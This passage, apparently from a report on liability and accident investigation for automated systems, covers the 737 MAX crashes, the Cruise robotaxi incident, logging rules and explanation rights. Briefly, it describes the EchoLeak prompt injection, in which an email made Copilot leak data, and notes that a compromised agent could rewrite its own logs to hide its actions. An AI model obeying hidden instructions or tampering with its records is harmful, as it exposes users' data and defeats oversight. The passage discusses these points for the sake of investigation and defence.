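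European law defines a defect as a lack of safety, so a maker sued by a patient could also argue that software which misses a tumour performs badly but is not defective. The directive may help the patient, because it requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. Cancer-detection software is arguably such a product.

### The chemical plant under two laws

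Suppose the provider sold the cooling controller in 2027, and the burned worker brings a claim in either California or an EU country that has implemented the directive.

| | EU directive | California |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against the plant company | Outside the directive; national accident insurance or employment law applies | Workers' compensation pays without fault, and the worker generally cannot sue |
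| Claim against the model provider | No need to prove fault; software is a product | Strict liability if the court treats the software as a product; otherwise negligence |
| Getting the training data and test results | Court-ordered disclosure, with a presumption of defect if the provider fails to comply | Broad exchange of evidence before trial |
| "The model acted on its own" | Little use as a defence | Barred by AB 316 |
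| "Nobody could have known" | Succeeds only if the best available knowledge could not have revealed the defect | Possible under foreseeability |
| Plant company's own mistakes | Do not reduce what the provider owes the worker | Reduce what the provider owes for pain and suffering |

In Europe, the worker would point out that hot batches are a foreseeable use of a cooling controller and ask for the list of batches in the training data. If the provider handed over a list with no hot batches, the worker could argue strongly that a defect was likely. The provider could hardly claim that the defect was undiscoverable, since one simulated hot batch might have revealed it. It could try to blame the integrator, which had set the lowest cooling flow too low, because a component maker escapes liability if the fault lies in the design of the larger product. If that failed and both were liable, the worker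 could claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. The plant company could not use the directive to recover the cost of its damaged equipment.

In California, the worker would receive medical costs and part of the lost wages from workers' compensation fairly quickly, but would have to sue the provider or integrator to get anything for pain. If a jury decided that the plant company was half responsible, for approving the change without evidence and placing the vent pipe near a walkway, the other companies would owe only half of the damages for pain, and the worker could not sue the employer for the rest. AB 316 would stop the provider from blaming the controller, though the provider could still argue that the plant company was at fault.

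On these facts, the European worker has the better claim against the provider, mainly because the plant company's mistakes do not reduce that claim. The Californian worker will probably find evidence easier to obtain, since American courts give claimants wide access to a defendant's documents before trial.

### One payer, whatever the cause

Nuclear law avoids most of these arguments by deciding in advance who pays. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for harm from an accident there, even if it was not careless. Victims can claim only from the operator, a rule lawyers call *channelling*. The operator must carry insurance, and its liability is usually capped. Under the revised Paris Convention, the cap can be no lower than €700 million. The EU's product directive does not apply to nuclear accidents that such conventions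 cover.

Someone harmed by a release would therefore have to prove only that the accident caused the harm. The claim would be the same whether a pump, an operator or a learned controller was at fault. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has a similar effect in the United States. Suppliers there can in principle be liable, but the plant's insurance and a shared industry fund pay on their behalf.

Governments adopted these rules partly because suppliers would not sell reactor equipment if one accident could bankrupt them. Britain has applied part of the idea to self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

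Channelling is good for victims, at least up to the liability ceiling, but it weakens the supplier's incentive to be careful. The maker of a faulty reactor controller would owe the victims nothing. Under the conventions, the operator can recover its costs only from a maker whose contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. A company buying AI for a reactor has good reason to ask for such a clause, which the supplier has good reason to refuse.

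## What can accident investigators learn from the records?

Under the nuclear conventions, an operator can compensate victims before anyone knows why the reactor failed. Someone still has to find the cause, or the same fault may lead to another accident. In aviation, countries give that job to safety investigators, who by international agreement do not assign blame.

### Keeping safety apart from blame

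Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, governs aircraft accident investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Paragraph 3.1, which SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces, makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation. The countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture may each appoint a representative, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. ICAO expects a preliminary report within 30 days and encourages a public final report within a year.

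Investigators depend on information from people who may have made mistakes. A mechanic who skipped a test may be the only person who knows about it, and has little reason to admit it if doing so could lead to prison. Annex 13 therefore also protects witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. A country may release them for purposes other than accident investigation only if the responsible authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation or future ones.

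American law also bars anyone from using any part of a report by the NTSB, the agency that investigated the Tempe crash, in a civil action for damages (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)). The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies this bar to the report that contains the board's own conclusions, including the probable cause. Claimants can use the investigator's factual report, which is a separate document. Lawyers still disagree about which material is excluded. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a federal court excluded a board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, although the other side argued that factual information was admissible. In practice, a claimant can show a jury how fast an aircraft was flying, but needs another expert to explain why it crashed.

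The bar covers claims for damages but not criminal trials, and criminal cases cause more trouble for investigators. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common reason for late or missing accident reports. In some countries the authorities suspend the safety investigation, or restrict investigators' access to evidence, until the criminal case ends. In March 2026 ICAO amended Annex 13 to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations, including by handing the investigation to another country (ICAO, 2026). The changes apply from November 2028, according to a presentation by Thormodsson.

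### The software in the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes show how much investigators can learn when the automation follows fixed rules. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines than earlier 737s had and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to help compensate for them. MCAS was meant to improve the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls.

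KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how MCAS worked:

1. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up.
2. If the angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control columns.
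4. Five seconds after they did so, MCAS could push the nose down again if the angle still appeared too high.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but only one flight control computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side. One false reading was therefore enough to activate MCAS. Boeing also disabled a safeguard while MCAS was active. Pulling back on the column of a 737 normally interrupts an automatic nose-down command, but MCAS had to work against the pilot's pull.

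### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the stabilizer's motor, adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely. Their log entry mentioned neither the shaking nor the checklist they had used. Their safety report reached the airline outside office hours, and nobody processed it until the next day.

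Another crew took off in the same aircraft early the next morning as Lion Air Flight 610. The captain kept control for several minutes by repeatedly trimming the nose up, then handed over to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. One MCAS activation moved the stabilizer two units in eight seconds, and the first officer corrected only 0.2 of a unit. In the end the pilots were pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow an aircraft to require, and could not hold the nose up. All 189 people on board died.

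On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from two 737 MAX crashes to 346. As in the first crash, MCAS had reacted to a faulty sensor. Aviation authorities around the world then grounded the model.

The Lion Air investigators could trace the failure from the workshop to the crash. They had records of the sensor's false readings, the stabilizer's movements, the pilots' corrections and the cockpit conversation, and they knew the rule by which the controller moved the stabilizer in response to the readings. The flight data recorder did not record the warning flags that appear when a speed or altitude display fails, so the investigators inferred them from a saw-tooth pattern in other data. They also had to check what people told them, even under a no-blame rule. The Bali engineer gave them photographs as proof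 that the new sensor had passed its installation test, but the photographs were of another aircraft.

Boeing's changes to MCAS followed from this explanation. The revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer so far that the pilots can't counteract it by pulling back on the control column.

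### Nine contributing factors

The software did what Boeing designed it to do, so a large part of the investigation concerned why the design had seemed acceptable. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as a "major" failure, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in time. With that rating, Boeing did not have to use two sensors.

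KNKT listed nine contributing factors in chronological order and said that the order did not show how much each one contributed. The right-hand column below shows who was best placed to prevent each factor and is not part of KNKT's list.

| Contributing factor | Best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, though consistent with industry guidelines | Boeing and its regulator, the FAA |
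| Approval of a single sensor on the basis of those assumptions | Boeing and the FAA |
| A design that depended on one sensor | Boeing |
| No guidance on MCAS in manuals or training | Boeing and the FAA |
| A missing alert that the two sensors disagreed | Boeing |
| Wrong calibration of the replacement sensor | Repair company |
| No certainty that the engineer tested the sensor properly after fitting it | Maintenance company |
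| An incomplete log entry after the previous flight | Previous crew |
| Poor handling of many alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls | Accident crew and the airline that trained them |

The missing alert shows how small decisions accumulated. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have it, but the software delivered to the company made it work only with an optional display that about 20% of airlines bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display, so neither its pilots nor its engineers saw the alert.

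Nurcahyo Utomo, an investigator, said that if any one of the nine factors had been absent, "the accident may not have happened", according to Arkansas Online (2019). This helps with prevention because it identifies nine places to intervene. It is much less useful to a court, which may have to divide responsibility into percentages, as the Florida jury did in the Tesla case. KNKT deliberately assigned no percentages.

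### Who answered for the 346 deaths

Prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it from the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. The group then deleted all mention of MCAS from its report, and airlines' manuals left it out too.

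In March 2022, after less than three days of testimony, a jury acquitted former Boeing test pilot Forkner of deceiving the FAA. The prosecution relied heavily on his instant messages to a colleague, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*. His lawyers called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials, according to HeraldNet's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. FLYING reported that one juror described the problem as a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". That fits the investigators' findings fairly well, though a communication failure cannot itself be prosecuted.

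The company's case lasted longer. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and improved its compliance. In January 2024, two days before that agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025 the department, under a new administration, proposed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion, as described in Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026):

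- $444.5 million for the victims' families, or about $1.28 million for each person who died
- $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes
- $243.6 million as a fine

Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which was a real possibility after Forkner's trial. O'Connor approved the dismissal in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to block it. A federal appeals court upheld his decision in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

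The families disagreed about the outcome. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reported that, according to Boeing's lawyer, more than 60 supported the deal. Yamat reported in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* that Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law, felt there could be no "meaningful accountability without a trial". Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now considered it too late.

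Investigators explained the accident almost completely, and Boeing paid large sums, but no court convicted anyone. The charges were about deceiving a regulator, so prosecutors had to prove what someone knew and intended, which a flight recorder does not store. They charged nobody for choosing a single sensor, which KNKT found met every certification requirement.

### When the company holds the records

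KNKT could examine the aircraft's recorders itself, but after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, public officials depended on what Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, showed them. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Engineers whom Cruise later hired found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

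Cruise staff met officials from several agencies the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct. The firm found that staff had meant the video to show what happened without their explaining it, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, also left out the dragging. The California DMV said the video it saw had ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned what happened next from another agency. Cruise disputed this.

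| Authority | What it did |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Imposed a $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
| NHTSA | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and required further reports |
| US Department of Justice | Obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in 2024; Cruise admitted filing a false report, and prosecutors deferred the case |

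Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other leaders, but prosecutors charged only the company. The financial penalties totaled about $2.1 million. The suspension had a far greater effect because it took the cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

All four actions concerned, at least in part, what Cruise had told officials or left out. The car's fault alone might have led to a recall and a software update. Tesla's missing collision snapshot raised a similar problem in a civil case. In both cases, the company controlled access to a detailed record.

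### What recorders have to store

Aviation rules avoid much of this problem by requiring a recorder that survives the crash and that public investigators can open. Rules for cars are newer and require less.

| Recorder | What it stores | How much it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | On newer US airliners, at least 88 kinds of measurement, including speed, control positions and engine power | 25 hours | Some cockpit warnings; the software's intermediate steps |
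| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech and other sounds | 2 hours on many aircraft; 25 hours on newer ones | What the screens showed |
| Event data recorder in a car | Speed, braking, accelerator, seat belts and airbags | In the US, 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 under a 2024 rule | What the car's software detected |
| Storage system for automated driving | Times at which the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or failed | 2,500 entries, or about six months of use | Sensor readings and the reasons for a manoeuvre |

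UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. Countries that apply it require the car to record the date, time and software version for each event. The record is mainly meant to show whether the person or the system was driving, which would settle many disputes over a British user-in-charge's immunity. An amendment in force since 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and added lane changes to the events the car must record. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a broader draft regulation on automated driving, which would also require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report serious events.

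Neither of the car recorders would have explained the Tempe crash. An event data recorder would have shown that the car was doing 39 mph and did not brake, and Regulation 157's storage system would have shown that the software was in control until the last moment. The NTSB learned that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg only because Uber's test car kept a much fuller log.

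Cost is a fair objection to fuller logs in cars, whose cameras and other sensors produce far too much data to keep from every journey. It is a poor objection at the chemical plant. Suppose the cooling controller reads 200 sensors once a second and stores each reading in 8 bytes:

200 × 8 × 86,400 ≈ 138 million bytes a day

That is about 50 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card.

### What an investigator of an AI system would need

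Investigators could understand what MCAS did from its inputs because its rule was written down. With a learned controller, they also need a copy of the model, because the rule exists only in the trained network. For an agent built on a language model, they need an even longer record, because the agent works through many steps and collects new information along the way.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods from aviation and other hazardous industries to look for three kinds of cause. *System factors* arise in development, such as poor training data or a fault in the surrounding code. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, such as a malicious web page. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that it thinks like a person.

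To tell these apart, they want logs of everything that went into and came out of each component, documentation of the system and its changes, and details of every tool the agent used. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to compile a similar list for security incidents. Applied to the plant and to an agent, the two lists come to roughly this:

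| What to keep | Learned cooling controller | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The trained network and the date of its last retraining | The model, its standing instructions and the code around it |
| Inputs | Sensor readings as the network received them | All text the agent read, including web pages and its stored memory |
| Settings | The integrator's lowest permitted flow | Permissions, and how much randomness the program allowed |
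| Actions | Each command, and what the valve then did | Each tool call, the reply, and whose account the agent used |
| Human interventions | Alarms, screens shown and switches to manual | Approvals, refusals and what the person saw first |

None of the mandatory recorders captures every item in the table. A flight recorder captures inputs and actions well, while the system required by Regulation 157 captures the software version and handovers.

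Pustozerova and colleagues advise recording separately the autonomy that designers gave an agent and the autonomy it had during the incident, as well as the tools it could use and those it did use. For example, an agent may nominally need approval for every payment while its user has told it to go ahead without asking. They also advise recording delegation, because an agent may act for a person directly or through another agent. Without that record, investigators may find the harmful command but not who issued it.

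Detailed records can also be useless if they describe events at the wrong level. A log may show where on a web page an agent clicked, when the investigator needs to know that it pressed the "approve" button. And sometimes the harm comes from how a group of agents interact, even though each one works as its designers intended.

Public information can leave the cause of an AI failure unclear, as it did with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Before Microsoft fixed it, an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without its user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the published advisories that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious email and the harmful output. But they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's or had recognised them as foreign and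 followed them anyway, a kind of uncertainty that KNKT did not face about MCAS. The two faults may call for different repairs.

### Keeping the records and sharing them

Full logs contain private messages and trade secrets, so companies have reasons to delete them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for nothing to be stored. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a standard period, and longer if anyone reports an incident or if the agent can spend money or do serious damage. Incident reports would contain edited extracts, and investigators could ask for the rest. The EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which Pustozerova and colleagues say may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

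An agent with access to its own log might be able to rewrite it, which an aircraft cannot do to its flight recorder. A compromised agent could hide what it did, and an attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that leaves no trace in the report. The obvious precaution is to store the log where the agent cannot change it, although Pustozerova and colleagues consider reliable protection an open research problem.

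An engineer trying to reproduce an incident needs different evidence from a court, which has to know that nobody altered the logs. The American rule on NTSB reports could be a workable model for AI. Claimants in damages suits could use the facts in a log, but not the investigators' analysis or the staff interviews behind it. Such a rule would also need a penalty for concealment, because it would not have helped in the case of Cruise, which withheld the facts.

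Under the EU's 2014 rules on reporting aviation incidents, staff must report some events and may report others. The rules require names to be removed from the reports and protect staff who make honest mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues see these rules as a model for AI and contrast them with the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, which applies only when harm has occurred. Lion Air's flight on the evening of 28 October 2018 harmed nobody, but KNKT concluded that it was a serious incident that should have had its own investigation. The next flight left before anyone had read the report on it.

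## What explanations do regulators require?

Accident investigators can read a recorder's data and work out what a system did. Most other people have to ask the company that built or used it, and the law entitles them to different information. A regulator may ask for the design file, an operator for a usable manual, and a rejected borrower for the reasons behind one decision. Writers use "transparency" and "explainability" for all of these, so two people can agree that AI should be explainable but expect different information.

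| What companies must provide | Mainly for whom | Source of the rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of events | Regulators, and the companies themselves | AI Act, Article 12 | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Documentation of the system | Regulators | AI Act, Article 11 | Same dates |
| Information an operator can interpret | Plant operators, pilots, doctors | AI Act, Article 13; European aviation proposal; guidance on medical devices | Article 13 starts on the same dates; the aviation and medical texts are not binding |
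| Reasons for one decision | The person affected | EU data protection law; US credit law; AI Act, Article 86 | In force, with doubts about Article 86 |

### Logs and design files

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must capture events that help people notice when a system has become dangerous or changed substantially, and that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

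For other systems, the provider must determine which events are relevant. The maker of the plant's cooling controller could log every command to the valve but only hourly averages of the sensor readings, and might persuade a regulator that this was enough for monitoring. An investigator could not then rerun the model on the original readings.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that describes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the training data, the tests, and what the developers designed the system to optimise. That last item would have been among the most useful in the chemical-plant accident, because the developers had rewarded the controller for saving energy. Regulators can demand the documentation. The Act does not entitle the plant company or the burned worker to see it, although a court could order its disclosure in a compensation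 claim.

The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but providers and deployers need to keep the logs they control for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. An inspector who arrives nine months after an accident might therefore find that the logs from it have been deleted.

### What the operator gets

Article 13 covers the information a provider owes the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. It must also come with instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy, the human oversight it needs, how to collect and read its logs, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it may endanger people.

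The wording is softer on explanations of individual outputs. The instructions must describe the features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a provider could apparently comply with a model nobody can interpret, as long as it describes the model's limits honestly. This concession is smaller than it looks, because the sentence "we have not tested this controller on batches above 90 degrees" would have helped the plant's operator more than an account of how the neural network weighs its inputs.

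Requirements may differ for some products. The 2026 amendments, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allow the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where product-safety law already gives equal protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say where. Unlike AI in machinery, AI in products such as lifts and medical devices must still comply by August 2028, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

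### Pilots and investigators

Aviation regulators have distinguished most clearly between the audiences for an explanation. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and at the right time. It describes two kinds. *Development and post-operations explainability* is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities who approve it and the investigators who examine it after an accident. *Operational explainability* is for pilots and air traffic controllers while they use the system.

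Pilots and investigators need such different explanations that one suited to either group is nearly useless to the other. If a system advises a crew to divert to another airport, the pilots need a line on a screen that they can read in a few seconds, such as "fog at destination by 18:40, fuel for one alternative". In the last minute before landing, they may need no explanation at all. An investigator needs the model version, every input, and the system's test results in similar weather, and has months to study them.

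Under the concept paper, a developer must work out which outputs need an explanation, how detailed it should be and when the crew should see it, and check that the explanation is valid. The system should warn the crew when it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, and record the data that people will need to explain its behaviour afterwards.

The warning about unusual conditions may be the most practical item on the list, although it does not explain any decision. It only requires knowing the limits of the network's design and training, without having to understand the network itself. The three nuclear regulators similarly recommend an alarm that shows when the AI is uncertain.

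EASA put these ideas into its first formal regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, and the consultation ran until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act without supervision. It consists of specifications and guidance, and the agency planned a second proposal to incorporate them into the rules for each branch of aviation.

The AI Act's duties apply to aircraft only indirectly. When the Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs and on information for operators. This obligation has applied since 27 July 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

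### Medical devices

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies define transparency as how clearly a maker communicates appropriate information about a device to the people who need it, including patients and doctors. That information covers the device's purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. Explainability is narrower and concerns how well people can understand that logic.

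A company can therefore follow these principles even if its device's reasoning is obscure, provided it discloses how well the device performs, for which patients, and where its training data were thin. The regulators' priorities are defensible, because a radiologist who learns that a program misses a third of tumours in dense breast tissue knows when to distrust it. A coloured patch marking "important" pixels on one scan may look like an explanation without telling the radiologist when the program is unreliable.

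American law also rewards explanation more directly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device, and so from FDA regulation. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, however good its explanations are. Of the imaginary diagnostic systems that Wei and colleagues describe, a text-based AI Colleague may therefore avoid regulation that an Oracle would face.

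This gives companies a reason to show their evidence, but the exemption assumes that a doctor who can check will do so. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists resisted fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

### A refused phone contract

People whose data a computer has scored often have a right to an explanation of a particular decision, while patients and passengers rarely do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give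 their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because that phrase appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has settled most of the argument in two cases about credit scores.

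The first, decided in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank or another third party "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant would have no right to learn from the agency how it had calculated the score, and could only ask the bank, which generally would not know.

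In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

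A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what information a woman should receive about the score a company had given her. The expert listed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

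In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision mechanism worked and of the result it produced in their case. However complex the system, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them.

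The judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation that tells the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For CK, this might be "we would have approved the contract if you had lived at your address for two years instead of six months". These explanations are short, help people decide what to do next, and do not reveal the formula. They can also be selective, because a dozen changes might have reversed the refusal and the company chooses which to mention. It may mention the address rather than a factor that would embarrass it, such as the customer's age.

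Dun & Bradstreet had also cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. The Court ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling binds other national courts faced with a similar issue, according to the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

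This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves most of the checking to officials. The words "actually applied" require a *faithful explanation*, one that names the factors that produced the decision. Customers usually cannot tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. CK could see that something was wrong only because her score contradicted the refusal.

The GDPR also does not help someone hurt by a machine that was not processing data about them. The cooling controller worked from temperatures and pressures, so the burned worker cannot use Article 15 to find out why it cut the flow. The restriction to "solely" automated decisions excludes cases in which an employee actually weighs the score along with other evidence.

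### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B. They must give the specific, principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

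The requirement suits a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose the pass mark is 180:

| Factor | This applicant | Average applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 30 | 65 | −35 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Age of oldest account | 45 | 40 | +5 |
| Total | 165 | 220 | −55 |

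The lender picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, a method the official commentary on Regulation B accepts. The letter would list high card balances and a short time in the job as the reasons. The kind of explanation the European judges suggested would instead start from the 15 points the applicant was missing, and might say how much debt they would have had to pay off to gain them.

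A neural network doesn't list points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a separate method. This produces a *post-hoc explanation*, and two such methods can rank the factors differently. A letter based on the wrong ranking would breach the rule even if nobody at the lender knew it was wrong.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). Lenders had to give these reasons even if someone else had supplied the model, according to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could not just tick a box on the bureau's sample form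 if none of the printed reasons was accurate.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day because its policy was now not to issue guidance, and it said it would review whether to reinstate any of them. As the National Consumer Law Center points out, the bureau did not question the documents' content or conclusions in its notice. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reported a similar new circular from May 2026, but its number, 2026-03, and its contents are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two.

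The circulars only interpreted the law. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so a lender that uses a model it cannot explain still takes a legal risk, though the federal bureau is less likely to pursue it.

The larger change is in what applicants can do with the reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. The changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO summary does not mention refusal notices. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the new rule expressly eliminates disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others. An applicant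 may learn that the model marked them down for changing jobs often, and may be able to show that this hurts one group far more than another, yet have no claim on that ground under Regulation B.

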